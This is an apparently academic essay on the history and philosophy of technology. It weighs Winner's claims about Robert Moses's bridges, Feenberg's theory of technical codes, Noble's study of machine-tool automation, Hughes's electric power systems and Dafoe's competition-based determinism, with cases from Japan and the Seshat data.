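Kline and Pinch's study of farmers' cars went beyond the design stage, and it supports the reply that users create some of a machine's consequences. It also dealt with inequality by showing that men adapted the cars while women, whom rural society did not regard as technical experts, only operated the new machines. But this reply covers only people who use a technology. By the late 1970s the tomato harvester had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs, and the workers who lost them had no chance to reinterpret the harvester.

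Better research can add missing groups. Bijker's 1995 history of the bicycle gives manufacturers, Parliament and advertising larger roles than the 1984 version did, and he told researchers to use their judgement about whom to include. But he also wanted them to rely on categories that the people involved would have recognised, and those people may never have noticed who was absent. A researcher looking for excluded groups therefore has to bring her own list and give up that part of the method.

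Constructivists can answer the charge of indifference by saying that they suspend judgement to get the history right, and are free to judge the outcome afterwards. Bijker himself argued in 1993 that technology studies should return to the political issues that had inspired much of the early work. This is a fair defence of neutrality as a method, and Winner's most famous example shows why such caution is useful. But it does not answer the charge against a field whose members seldom go on to judge.

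### Robert Moses's bridges

Robert Moses directed the building of many of New York's roads, parks and bridges from the 1920s. According to Winner, he had some two hundred overpasses on Long Island built low to discourage buses, which were twelve feet tall. Some overpasses had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. White car owners could take his parkways to Jones Beach, a public park he had created, while the low bridges kept out poor and Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

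Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Caro's main witness was Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers. Caro's wording is weaker than that of many later versions. As quoted in NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, he wrote that buses had to use local roads, which made the trips "discouragingly long and arduous".

Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, raised several factual objections:

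- A railway had served Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways, so Black families could reach the beaches by other routes.
- American parkways in general excluded buses and trucks. Joerges found one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, which admitted buses only after long debate.
- Higher bridges would have cost much more, and Moses took care to fit each one to its landscape.
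- The evidence for his motive consists of two interviews given decades later. One was with Lee Koppelman, a planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick and inferred the purpose for himself.

Caro said that buses used other routes, and Winner wrote that the bridges limited access, so the existence of those routes refutes neither of them. The ban on buses is a more serious problem, because a low bridge adds nothing while the law keeps buses off the road. But *Robert Moses Is A Racist Whatever* (2022), a blog post, quotes an interview in which Caro recalls Shapiro saying that Moses's side had the legislation passed to keep poor people of colour away from Jones Beach. As Caro tells it, Shapiro added that legislators can always change a law, whereas a bridge is very hard to tear down. On this account, the bridges were meant to keep buses out even if the ban were repealed. The ban is equally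 consistent with Moses following the usual practice for parkways, so it matters whether his bridges were unusually low.

The planning historian Thomas Campanella went out and measured them. For *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017), he compared the original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on three other New York parkways of the 1920s. Braverman (2017), in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, reproduces the results:

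| Parkway | Bridges measured | Average clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Saw Mill River | 6 | 3.13 m |
| Hutchinson River | 7 | 3.08 m |
| Bronx River | 7 | 2.94 m |
| Southern State (Moses) | 20 | 2.73 m (eastbound) |

Campanella concluded that Shapiro seemed to have been right. Campanella's figures are evidence that Moses built lower bridges than others did, but they do not establish why. Winner gives the height of a bus as twelve feet (3.66 metres), which is more than the average clearance on any of the four roads. A bus that tall would have had trouble on all of them, so Moses's lower bridges could have made a difference only to shorter vehicles.

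Other evidence about his motives is mixed. Mobilities Journal's *Robert Moses' Southern State Parkway* states that buses needed permits to enter state parks, and that permits were very hard to get for buses carrying Black passengers. Yet Campanella found that Moses's plan for another beach, Jacob Riis Park, included places for buses to drop off passengers. The claim that he lowered the bridges to exclude people is plausible, but it still depends largely on Shapiro's account.

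Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper answered Joerges in the same issue of *Social Studies of Science*. They printed a bus timetable and said they had considered publishing it alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published" (quoted in Berry 2015, a post to a historians' mailing list). But they declined to conclude that Winner was wrong. They called the story an urban legend that no evidence could finally settle, and argued that artefacts are ambivalent, so that a technology both has politics and does not. They added that Winner had designed his account of the bridges to keep out arguments about interpretation.

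Joerges, in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), replied that urban legends have no known author or traceable documents, while the story of Robert Moses's bridges has both. He also expected people to cite the story less in future, but Woolgar and Cooper judged its staying power more accurately. Brasuell (2021), in *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, reports that Pete Buttigieg, then US transportation secretary, alluded to it at a press conference and set off a national argument.

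However, a story can persist even when evidence could settle whether it is true. Campanella's measurements ruled out one explanation of the bridges, and better records might rule out others. The timetable proves little because Caro never denied that buses could reach the beach.

Joerges also claimed more generally that built things get their power from rules about who may use them, and only rarely from their form. The parkways are a poor example of this. NYC Urbanism mentions a bus full of high-school students that hit a low bridge on the Southern State. The driver had evidently ignored the rule against buses, but the bridge stopped the bus anyway. The bridges still block buses today, whatever Moses intended, and a New York brochure, *Stay Off Parkways* (2020), warns bus drivers that their vehicles will not fit.

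### Designs that settle a political question

Winner had a better example than Moses for his claim that a design can settle a political matter. In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines at his Chicago reaper factory for about $500,000. He was fighting the moulders' union and wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men". Unskilled workers could run the machines, but the castings were worse and more expensive than before. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

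Winner relied on the historian Robert Ozanne, who had a statement of McCormick's motive, and the poor castings make efficiency an unlikely explanation for keeping the machines. The case also complicates Klein and Kleinman's picture, because the moulders were well organised, yet McCormick used the machinery to destroy their union rather than negotiating with them over it. The police were suppressing Chicago's labour movement at the same time, which also contributed to the union's destruction.

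Winner thought that a design could have political effects nobody intended. Ordinary buildings, buses and pavements excluded many disabled people from public life, mostly because designers had neglected their needs. Disabled Americans organised during the 1970s, and designers began to alter these structures. The political effects of a design can therefore last for generations without being permanent. To show that a design had such effects, a historian needs to identify a feasible alternative that would have treated people differently, but does not need to prove that anyone intended harm.

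### Technologies that require a form of rule

Winner's other thesis was that some technologies are political however people design them. He distinguished technologies that require certain social arrangements from those that are only strongly compatible with them. Advocates of solar power, for example, made only the weaker claim that it suited a democratic society. He also distinguished arrangements inside the technical system from those in the society around it.

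Friedrich Engels argued in 1872, against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority, that large-scale industry strictly requires it. Even if workers owned the cotton mills, he wrote, the spinners would have to keep fixed hours because the steam engine set the pace of all their work. The business historian Alfred Chandler similarly argued that railways could not run safely and regularly without a hierarchy of managers. Langdon Winner left open whether large systems require hierarchy or merely suit it, because Swedish car workers had assembled vehicles in teams and Yugoslav workers had managed whole plants.

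Winner's clearest case is the atom bomb, which he thought must have a rigid chain of command under any government. This is a practical necessity for any state that wants reliable control of the weapon. The requirement applies only inside the weapon system, however, and Winner noted that democracies have to stop such habits of command from spreading beyond it.

The thesis is much weaker when extended to society as a whole. Winner quoted the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who thought that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in a totalitarian state. He also cited the legal scholar Russell Ayres, who expected that governments would curtail civil liberties for fear of theft if they recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. France has used recycled plutonium in its reactors since the 1980s and remains a democracy, which counts heavily against Hayes's view. Ayres predicted only pressure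 on rights. Testing his prediction would require comparing surveillance and policing in countries that do and do not recycle plutonium.

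## Feenberg's technical code

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues that industrial machinery suits managers because it developed under their control, and that a more democratic society could have built productive machinery of another kind. He thinks Engels reversed cause and effect in claiming that large-scale industry needs hierarchy whoever owns the factories. Feenberg drew on the constructivists for evidence that designs could have been different, and on his former teacher, Herbert Marcuse, for the account of power that Winner found missing from their work.

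### Marcuse's objection to Weber

Marcuse belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of German Marxist thinkers who argued that modern technical reason had become a means of domination. He was answering the sociologist Max Weber, who described modern history as "rationalization", the spread of calculation and control through social life. Weber expected rationalization to end in an "iron cage" of bureaucracy.

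Feenberg (1992), in *Subversive Rationalization*, explains Marcuse's reply that Weber had conflated two kinds of control. People in every society try to control nature, but managers under the wage system have a special need to control workers. Farmers and craftsmen gain directly from producing more, but wage earners usually do not, so employers have to find ways to keep them working. Employers eventually transferred part of this task from overseers to machines.

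Feenberg's example is the assembly line, which sets the pace of work and divides it into steps that need little skill. He argues that it counts as progress only where managers have to impose discipline, and that the members of a workers' cooperative would have looked for other ways to raise output. His argument is only partly convincing, because an assembly line also saves time by bringing the work to the worker, and a cooperative would value that too.

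The Frankfurt School had written little about actual machines. In *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), Feenberg complained that none of its members came close to describing the "new technology" their criticism called for. He also rejected the more familiar views that technology is a set of neutral tools and that it is a force that remakes every society in the same way. He found the second view in Ellul and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Under either view, people can only accept technology or limit its reach. Feenberg called technology "ambivalent", meaning that values enter into its design as well as its use, and that different values could produce different designs.

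### From a choice to a standard

Feenberg's argument has four steps:

1. Technical criteria usually leave engineers with several workable designs. This is the "underdetermination" of technology.
2. The social groups with influence over the design select one of them.
3. Their choice passes into standards, laws and the training of engineers.
4. Later engineers take these requirements for granted and optimise whatever remains open, so the finished design looks like the product of efficiency alone.

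Underdetermination also arises because people may redefine a problem while engineers are solving it, as cyclists did when they came to want transport as well as sport. Feenberg considers this second source more conclusive than the first.

A technical code is a set of social requirements that people have built into a design standard and now see as purely technical. A rule about the thickness of a boiler wall, for example, contains a judgement about how many deaths are acceptable, but an engineer can follow the rule without considering it. In 1992 Feenberg wrote that the code expresses the "standpoint" of the dominant groups. *Critical Constructivism*, his later defence of the theory, describes the code more neutrally as an ideal type, or simplified model, of how social and technical requirements intersect. The later definition is better because weaker groups sometimes win disputes over design.

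A code is a requirement that later designers have to comply with, whereas closure is the end of a dispute. A code can exist without any dispute if nobody thought to question the requirement. It also helps explain why a settlement lasts, since engineers who never heard of the original dispute learn its result as part of their trade.

Winner's politics of artefacts concerns the effects of a particular design, while a technical code governs a whole class of designs. New York's parkways illustrate both. Campanella's measurements suggest that low bridges were usual on these roads. If so, the designers probably shared an assumption about who would use them, and that assumption would belong to a technical code. Any further exclusion that Robert Moses achieved by building his bridges even lower would be an example of Winner's politics of artefacts.

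### Bursting boilers

The American steamboat is the case that best fits the theory. Feenberg, drawing on the historian John Burke, reports that hundreds of boiler explosions killed or injured more than 5,000 people between 1816, when reformers first proposed regulation, and 1852, when an effective law came into force. Shipowners objected to the cost of safer boilers and argued that the growing number of riverboat passengers showed public confidence. But politicians found they could win votes by demanding safety.

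The accident rate fell dramatically once the law required improvements. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers later issued uniform codes, and wall thickness and safety valve design became part of what engineers meant by a boiler. Nobody now treats these features as an added expense to weigh against a cheaper boiler that explodes more often, and Feenberg observes that violating the code to save money is "a crime, not a trade-off".

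The boiler case is good evidence for underdetermination. Dangerous boilers powered a growing trade for decades, and safer ones also worked, so something other than technical feasibility decided between them. But the law settled how safe a steam boiler had to be, and did not lead engineers to develop an alternative to steam power. Feenberg wants to show that a different industrial civilisation is possible, and a series of choices on this scale would not be enough.

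Feenberg also goes too far when he says that a higher standard changes the definition of the object instead of imposing a price. A thicker boiler wall uses more iron, which costs money even if the accounts don't record the difference. That cost was still real after the law stopped owners from saving the money at their passengers' risk, even if later improvements reduced it.

### Children and spinning frames

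In 1844 the British Parliament debated a bill to limit factory hours for women and children. Opponents warned that it would ruin manufacturers who faced foreign competition, and one member called such regulation "a false principle of humanity". Feenberg treats this as an early case of people mistaking a social arrangement for a technical necessity. Industry survived the reforms, and factory work became more intense. Children went to school and later entered the workforce with skills and discipline that designers came to rely on.

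Feenberg believes that child labour also influenced the design of the machines, and has pointed to old photographs in which the equipment seems to match the workers' small stature. A well-known photograph by Lewis Hine, who documented child labour for American reformers, suggests otherwise. In *Bibb Mill No. 1, Macon, Ga*, Hine (1909) noted that some boys and girls at a Georgia cotton mill had to climb onto the spinning frame to mend broken threads and replace empty bobbins, so the frame was evidently not built to their height. Evidence from one American mill cannot establish what English machine builders did sixty years earlier, but it shows that employers could use very young workers without scaling the machinery to fit them.

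The order of events is also uncertain. Parliament restricted child labour in stages over several decades, while machinery was changing for other reasons. The laws may have led designers to plan for adults, or better machines may have made children less useful and the laws easier to pass. Historians could test this by comparing the machines that mills bought in American states that restricted child labour early with those bought in states that restricted it late. The case shows that the opponents' forecast of ruin was wrong, but it does not yet show that a technical code changed.

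### Primary and secondary instrumentalization

Feenberg developed a more general account of how social requirements enter technical objects. "Primary instrumentalization" covers what people do to make something available for technical use. "Secondary instrumentalization" covers how they fit it into a working device and a way of life. Each has four parts, which correspond roughly as follows, with Feenberg's examples.

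| Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|
| **Decontextualization:** people remove a thing from its surroundings, as when they take a tree trunk to make a wheel | **Systematization:** they combine the wheel with a handle and a container to make a wheelbarrow, and paint it against rust |
| **Reduction:** they keep the trunk's roundness and lose its shade and its value as a habitat | **Mediation:** they add ethical or aesthetic qualities, as when an arrow maker chooses a feather partly for ritual reasons |
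| **Autonomization:** the person acting feels little of the effect, as when a hunter feels slight pressure on his shoulder while the rabbit dies | **Vocation:** the work changes the person, who acquires a hunter's attitudes by hunting for a living |
| **Positioning:** managers and sellers place themselves where they can steer workers and consumers | **Initiative:** workers cooperate on their own terms, and users find purposes that nobody planned |

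Feenberg used this scheme to criticise Heidegger and Jürgen Habermas, a later member of the Frankfurt School. He thought both had described only the primary column, which capitalism emphasises, and mistaken it for the essence of technology. A society could emphasise the secondary column much more without giving up technology.

Many readers took "primary" to mean "earlier", as if engineers made a neutral object and society then added meanings. *Critical Constructivism* corrects this with the example of timber. Felling a tree and stripping its bark are primary operations, but the construction industry's requirements already determine which trees loggers fell and how thick the boards will be. The two columns therefore describe aspects of one process. Feenberg admits he encouraged the mistake by writing that capitalism eliminated secondary instrumentalizations, when in fact it replaced the traditional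 ones. In 2017 he renamed the pair "causal functionalization" and "cultural functionalization". Under either name, the scheme shows where to look for social influences but does not predict which ones will prevail.

### The Minitel and democratic rationalization

In the early 1980s the French telephone company began distributing small terminals, called Minitels, that gave subscribers access to databases over the telephone line. It hoped to increase telephone traffic and save on printed directories. Its planners feared that households would reject anything resembling office equipment, so they made the Minitel look like an accessory to the telephone. Feenberg thinks this design suggested to some users that they should be able to talk to one another. Many subscribers soon used it for anonymous conversation, in search of amusement, companionship and sex. This turned an information service into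 a means of communication, and designers began to build that use into the system.

Feenberg used the term "subversive rationalization" for technical changes that people without control over a system bring about to meet needs that the system did not serve. He renamed it "democratic rationalization" in *Questioning Technology* (1999). Weber would have considered the original phrase a contradiction because he assumed that resistance to rationalization had to be irrational. Feenberg replies that the people who resist often want a system that works better, by a broader measure of what it should do.

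In *Is Critical Constructivism Critical Enough?*, the philosopher Alberto Romele (2022) doubts that the Minitel was democratic in any strong sense. He points out that the telephone company adapted to its users and made money from them. It profited from traffic to services that other firms sold over the network, including adult chat lines whose operators posed as receptive women. Romele calls this absorption, whereas Feenberg had written that users "hacked" the network.

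The two accounts are compatible, since users changed what the network was for but did not gain control over it. Cressman, in *The Necessity of Critique* (2022), defines democratic interventions broadly enough to include disc jockeys who turned turntables into musical instruments, because such unplanned uses reveal the limits of expert planning whatever the users intend. The Minitel qualifies by that standard, but calling it "democratic" in this sense implies very little about who holds power.

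People with AIDS provide a better example. Doctors had restricted access to experimental treatments, partly out of paternalistic concern for patients' welfare. Many of these patients already had political networks through the gay rights movement, and they used them to open up access. They changed both the rules of clinical research and how patients used it.

In his later work, Feenberg describes how such pressure becomes a new design. The pressure usually begins after a technology is in use and concerns a single problem. In Flint, Michigan, for example, residents noticed the colour and smell of their tap water, and a scientist who tested it for them found lead. Citizens speak of health or safety, and experts translate these demands into specifications. Feenberg hopes the results will often satisfy both sides, as he thinks the electric car satisfies both environmentalists and commuters. Sometimes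 they will, but the steamboat owners had little reason to look for a safer design until a law forced them to.

### Whether competition leaves a choice

A design has to work and also survive in the market. If one of several workable designs is slightly cheaper, firms that adopt it may drive out the rest, and the preferences of designers and managers will hardly matter. Feenberg's Marxism makes this objection harder to answer, because *Critical Constructivism* argues that markets compel capitalists to act in a particular way "or disappear from the scene", regardless of their motives. If so, managers have little choice about what to write into a technical code.

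Feenberg can answer that firms compete under rules that determine which costs they have to count. Once the law required safer boilers, every steamboat owner had to pay for them, and the owners went on competing, now with safer boats. A society can therefore choose a technical code that no single firm could choose on its own.

This answer is sound where one authority governs all the competitors. American riverboats had no foreign rivals on the Mississippi. British mills had rivals abroad but survived regulation anyway, so foreign competition left more room for regulation than the mill owners had claimed. Competition might leave much less room in an industry with thinner margins, or between states at war, which have no common authority. Underdetermination is therefore a matter of degree, and Feenberg offers no way to measure it.

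### Similar factories under communism

The Soviet Union abolished private ownership of industry, but its factories resembled Western ones in machinery and management. Feenberg accepts that no communist country produced "a fundamentally distinctive stock of devices". This looks like evidence that industrial technology requires control from above, or at least that capitalism does not explain it.

*Critical Constructivism* replies that the Soviets copied machines and management methods that Western firms had developed to control an unmotivated workforce, and so imported the social influences built into them. Feenberg had made a similar argument about Japan, which imported vast amounts of Western technology to protect its independence. Japanese intellectuals of the 1940s hoped for a modernity of their own but proposed no concrete alternative. Feenberg concluded that only a strong state can shelter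 a separate culture from the world market, and that such a state relies on the authoritarian techniques it has imported.

If the Soviets copied capitalist factories, that explains the resemblance without assuming that only one kind of factory is possible. It does not explain why they kept the same kind of factory for some seventy years, when they had many engineers and strong ideological reasons to develop something else. Soviet managers also wanted obedient workers, and Feenberg himself writes that the same technical rationality prevails in all industrial societies "insofar as they are managed from above". On that reading, hierarchy is the cause, and the code is "capitalist" only in origin.

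The evidence cannot distinguish this explanation from the determinist one, because both predict similar factories in the two systems. A better test would be an industrial economy in which workers controlled the design of machinery as well as the running of the plant. If its engineers still developed the assembly line, that would be strong evidence against Feenberg's claim.

### Whether the theory assumes equal debate

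Romele argues more broadly that Feenberg criticises Habermas in theory but returns to him in practice. Habermas held that democratic decisions should come from open discussion, in which people are persuaded by the better argument. Feenberg hopes to spread "collegiality", the self-government that doctors and teachers sometimes enjoy, and to bring citizens and experts into dialogue. Romele thinks this assumes that participants are reasonable and of roughly equal standing. He cites the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that the force of an argument depends partly on the status of the person making it. People with high status also tend to set the rules of debate, and groups that gain entry may later exclude others.

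Romele prefers the "agonism" of the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, in which opponents accept one another's right to compete but do not expect to agree. Part of Feenberg's defence of his theory, in the same 2022 volume, bears on this criticism. He acknowledges that democratic publics can make bad decisions, citing the anti-vaccination movement. He also writes that experts may not listen until they face political pressure that looks hostile. But he still describes the purpose of that pressure as communication, and its best result as a design that combines the aims of both sides, so Romele is right about Feenberg's hopes for reform.

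The technical code does not depend on those hopes. Congress could compel the steamboat owners, so it did not need to persuade them in a debate among equals. Agonism does not remove the problem of unequal power. Romele concedes that a large company can exhaust a small group of opponents, and suggests that contenders would need equal resources. He also grants that a conflict over technology must eventually end with a product, which will suit some people and exclude others.

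## Small-scale cases and long-run patterns

A historian who studies steamboat boilers or Minitel terminals can find out who wanted what and who got their way. Ellul wrote about modern civilisation as a whole, where individual choices seemed to him to cancel out. Determinists and constructivists may therefore disagree partly because they study technology at different scales.

### Misa's finding

In 1988 Misa reviewed ten years of writing about technology and found that authors' views varied with their discipline. Philosophers of technology were the keenest determinists. Business historians emphasised how technology had shaped the modern corporation, while labour historians described workers who blunted, altered or rejected the machines that managers introduced. Historians of cities, of physical science and of technology took positions in between.

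Misa's main finding was that scale divided authors within disciplines as well as between them. Those with a macro perspective, who studied large structures and long periods, treated machines as a cause of historical change, while those with a micro perspective, who looked closely at particular people and firms, did not. Misa thought that micro studies could not show machines causing such change.

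Historians who write on a large scale may work too far from the evidence. A writer who covers the industrialisation of Europe in one chapter has no room for the disputes behind each machine, so the machines seem to have developed on their own. Lynn White's claim that the stirrup produced feudalism looked much weaker once critics compared the Franks with the Anglo-Saxons.

But micro authors miss things too. The minutes of one committee may show its members arguing over several designs, but they cannot show that committees in ten other countries ended up with the same one. Micro and macro authors could both be reporting accurately if different processes dominate at different scales. Brey (2003) describes a similar gap between technology studies, which mostly deal with small and middle-sized subjects, and theories of modernity, which deal with whole societies. Callon and Latour would reject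 the division because they held that large actors are small ones with more ties.

Misa later proposed a compromise in the 1994 collection that Smith edited with Leo Marx, where he recommended studying institutions "between the firm and the market or between the individual and the state". He expected scholars working at this level to see both how society shapes technology and how technology shapes society. In *Findings follow framings*, Misa (2009) went further and called for studies that move between scales, because methods suited to different scales can give contradictory results. This is better advice, since a historian who works only at the middle level has also chosen a frame, one that favours finding mutual influence.

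### Traffic jams, gases and tides

Dafoe uses several analogies to defend the idea that different processes dominate at different scales. Every car in a traffic jam moves forwards, but the jam itself travels backwards as cars leave at the front and others join at the rear. The pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises predictably with its temperature, although nobody can say where a given molecule will go. Someone who watches the waves on a beach for a minute may not notice that the tide is coming in.

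The analogies show that a large pattern can exist even if close studies never find it, but they do not show that the history of technology contains one. The gas law holds because a container has so many molecules that their differences average out, whereas the world has only about two hundred states, and a single powerful one can change the outcome for the rest. The tide has a separate cause, mainly the moon's gravity, which astronomers can measure without looking at the sea. A determinist who claims that technology follows a similar pattern needs to identify a cause that can also be measured independently of the history it is meant to explain.

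The traffic jam is the closest analogy to history because it results entirely from people's decisions. It moves backwards because each driver brakes when the car ahead brakes. An observer in one car could not see the jam's direction but could confirm that drivers behave this way. Similarly, micro studies can test a macro theory by checking whether people acted for the reasons it gives.

### Noble and the machine tools

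David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) is one of the best-known small-scale studies of a technical choice. It is about the automation of metal-cutting lathes and milling machines in the United States after the Second World War. Engineers had two main ways to automate these machines.

In record-playback, a skilled machinist cut the first part by hand while a recorder stored the machine's movements on magnetic tape. The machine then made copies by playing back the tape. General Electric and Gisholt, a Wisconsin toolmaker, built working versions in the late 1940s. In numerical control, a programmer in an office calculated the path of the cutting tool from a drawing and encoded it as numbers on punched tape. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, promoted the idea. The Air Force paid for its development, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated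 a machine in 1952.

Noble argued that the choice between record-playback and numerical control was largely about who controlled the work. A General Electric engineer told him that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds and output, whereas numerical control moved these decisions to management. American manufacturers had just been through a huge wave of strikes. The MIT engineers liked a method that relied on mathematics instead of a craftsman's skill. The Air Force then created a market for numerical control by paying for more than a hundred of the machines in its contractors' factories. Record-playback got no comparable support, and its makers dropped it.

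Noble has good evidence about motives, but record-playback was not an equal rival for every job. A machinist could record only what he could cut by hand, and new aircraft needed curved parts that were extremely hard to make that way. If a dimension changed, he had to cut a new original, while a programmer could change some of the numbers. These limits mattered much less for the simpler parts that most workshops made, so record-playback was a real alternative for them and would have spared them the cost of programmers and computer time.

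Numerical control later spread to countries with very different labour relations, including Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union. American managers' fear of unions cannot explain why Soviet planners wanted the same machines, which seems to count against Noble. But these countries adopted a method that the US Air Force had already paid to develop, and nobody had spent a similar sum on its rival. From the 1970s, cheap microprocessors also let machinists write programs at the machine, so firms could adopt numerical control without moving all the planning to an office.

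Worldwide adoption weakens any claim that industry could have done without numerical instructions for long, especially once computers became cheap, but not Noble's claim about the 1950s, when managers and officers backed the method they expected to give them more control. Their choice affected a generation of machinists. Record-playback also proved useful elsewhere. Workers programmed some early paint-spraying robots by guiding the arm through the job.

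### Electric power in three cities

The historian Thomas Hughes worked on a larger scale than Noble. His *Networks of power* (1983) compared how Berlin, Chicago and London developed electricity supply between 1880 and 1930. Engineers in all three cities could buy much the same equipment, but they built very different systems.

Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single system with several large, turbine-driven power stations and low costs. Berlin also relied on a few large stations, according to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020). Greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations, which used ten frequencies and 24 voltages for distribution. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), Hughes remarks that a Londoner might use different kinds of electricity to make toast, light an office and read at home.

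Hughes found the cause in the laws that Parliament had passed since 1882, not in British engineers, who had good training, well-designed stations and access to American and German equipment. The laws protected the authority of parishes, vestries and counties, many of which had medieval boundaries. A local council could not regulate or buy a power system that extended far beyond its district, so councils resisted large systems. In 1905 the engineer Charles Merz was the leading witness for a bill to bring order to London's supply, but the bill did not pass.

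Hughes summed up the comparison in his chapter titles, which assign "the dominance of technology" to Chicago, "the primacy of politics" to London and a coordination of the two to Berlin. Spinuzzi (2004) objects that separating technology from politics in this way is a mistake. Hughes's own work supports the objection. American states granted utilities that accepted regulation a monopoly over a large area, and Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's system, encouraged this bargain. Chicago's power stations depended on favourable politics as much as London's small ones did.

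### Technological momentum

Hughes accepted neither determinism nor social constructivism as a complete account. He proposed "technological momentum", the inertia that large technical systems acquire as they grow. Engineers learn skills that suit the system, factories make its specialised parts, and banks and investors put money into it, so they all have reasons to keep it going. Hughes thought constructivism best explained young systems, which are still open to influence, and determinism best explained mature ones.

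A growing system also directs the work of inventors. Hughes called a component that lags behind the rest a "reverse salient", after a military term for a section of a front line that has fallen back. For example, when shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron and installed electric motors, the new magnetic fields disturbed the ship's compass. Naval guns could now fire much further, so small errors in direction mattered more. Nobody had planned the compass problem, but it was obvious to anyone who knew about ships. Elmer Sperry and other inventors responded with the gyrocompass, which does not depend on magnetism, and an arms race helped pay for their work.

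Momentum does not always favour larger or more efficient systems. In *Managing Change*, Hughes describes how the engineer Oskar von Miller watched small utilities multiply in Bavaria before the First World War. Each invested in equipment for its own voltage and frequency, and its technicians became attached to what they knew. Von Miller warned legislators that this momentum could soon make a regional system impossible. Merz worried about the same thing in Britain, where 230 private companies and 327 local authorities supplied electricity in 1916.

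Merz and his allies eventually succeeded. An Act of 1919 encouraged regional cooperation but gave nobody the power to enforce it. A second Act, in 1926, led to the world's first national grid. Its planners forecast that generating electricity would cost 42 per cent less in 1932 than it had in 1925.

The grid's managers also had to choose a standard frequency. Merz had helped build an unusually efficient regional system in north-east England, which ran at 40 cycles per second. They chose 50, because most British plant and most of Europe used it and manufacturers wanted to export. The north-east's suppliers and industrial customers objected, and by 1930 engineers estimated that conversion there would cost £9 million, compared with an original estimate of £10.5 million for the whole country. The government finally paid for the conversion with grants intended to relieve unemployment.

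A historian who studied London in 1905 would conclude that local politics determined how the city got its electricity. A historian who looked only at the 1890s and the 1930s would see Britain moving, like its rivals, towards large interconnected systems using alternating current. Both would be right. Local politics explains the system's layout and a two-decade delay that was expensive for Londoners. It does not explain why reformers in several countries wanted the same kind of system, since they were responding to savings that any engineer could calculate. But the savings alone were not enough to get the grid built. Merz also needed twenty years, two Acts of Parliament and a subsidy.

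Systems can also lose momentum. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, extends Hughes's phases to cover what happens after systems mature. A system that looks autonomous to one generation may be open to change again in the next.

### Competition between societies

Momentum explains why a system persists, but not why different societies should end up with similar ones. Dafoe offers a mechanism for this, which he calls "military-economic adaptationism". Military and economic competition between groups, he argues, forces their technologies and institutions along certain paths. The argument depends on three conditions:

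1. Groups differ in the technologies and institutions they use.
2. Some of these make a group richer or stronger in war than its rivals.
3. Competition is intense enough that weaker groups lose out, or copy the stronger ones before they do.

The theory does not require anyone to want the outcome. A ruler may dislike guns and the social changes that come with them, but if his neighbours adopt guns, he has to adopt them too or risk conquest. He is like the drivers braking in the traffic jam. People make every decision, but their choices are so constrained that the overall direction may be predictable.

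The theory implies that technology should look most autonomous where rivals are numerous and hostile, and over long periods, because selection takes time. People should have more freedom over design choices that have little effect on wealth or power, such as the frame angles of mountain bikes. They should also have more freedom when a government ends competition within its territory or a treaty restrains competition. The theory covers social arrangements as well as machines. If mass armies win wars, for example, states will need conscription and tax offices, whether or not their rulers want them.

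Dafoe's theory contradicts the strict autonomy thesis because it gives technical change a social cause, rivalry. But it supports the looser claim that technical change can escape the control of the people involved.

### Japan and the gun

Japan is a natural test because it went from intense warfare to long isolation and then to sudden competition with the industrial powers. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns in 1543, during a period of civil war. Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers, and warlords used them very effectively. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, ended the civil wars and later restricted foreign contact.

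In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin claimed that Japan largely abandoned firearms and returned to the sword. He presented this as proof that a society can reject a powerful technology. Critics of determinism found the story attractive, while determinists could reply that the rejection lasted only until American warships arrived in 1853.

Historians now reject much of Perrin's account. The shoguns controlled gun manufacture but did not abolish guns, and they required retainers to provide set numbers of them for military service. David Howell, a historian of Japan, has shown that farmers commonly used guns to protect their crops from wild animals. The improvement of military firearms did slow. Japanese gunsmiths kept making matchlocks while European armies moved to flintlocks and then percussion locks.

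The corrected story is weaker evidence that societies can give up a technology, but it fits Dafoe's theory quite well. Guns remained useful to farmers and to a government that wanted to keep order, so both kept them. With no serious wars after the 1630s, nobody had much reason to pay for better ones. The shoguns had created this situation politically, by defeating their rivals and closing most ports.

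The Meiji period supports the theory more directly. In 1863 and 1864, Western warships bombarded the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū. Both domains bought modern weapons and led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868. The new government abolished the domains, introduced conscription and built railways, under the slogan "rich country, strong army". Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

Even under this pressure, Japan's leaders had choices. They modelled the army first on France's and later on Prussia's, and the navy on Britain's. They also introduced the Western calendar and held balls in European dress. These last changes did not strengthen the army, but some ministers hoped they would persuade foreign governments to revise unequal treaties.

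### Ten thousand years of weapons

One country cannot establish a general pattern. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) looked for one in the Seshat databank, a collection of coded historical and archaeological data. They studied 35 areas around the world, each about 100 kilometres square. For each century, they recorded which of 46 military technologies the local society used on a significant scale. The data cover 373 societies, from autonomous villages to empires, over almost 10,000 years before the Industrial Revolution. The technologies fall into six groups (metals, projectiles, hand weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications), which together give each area a score.

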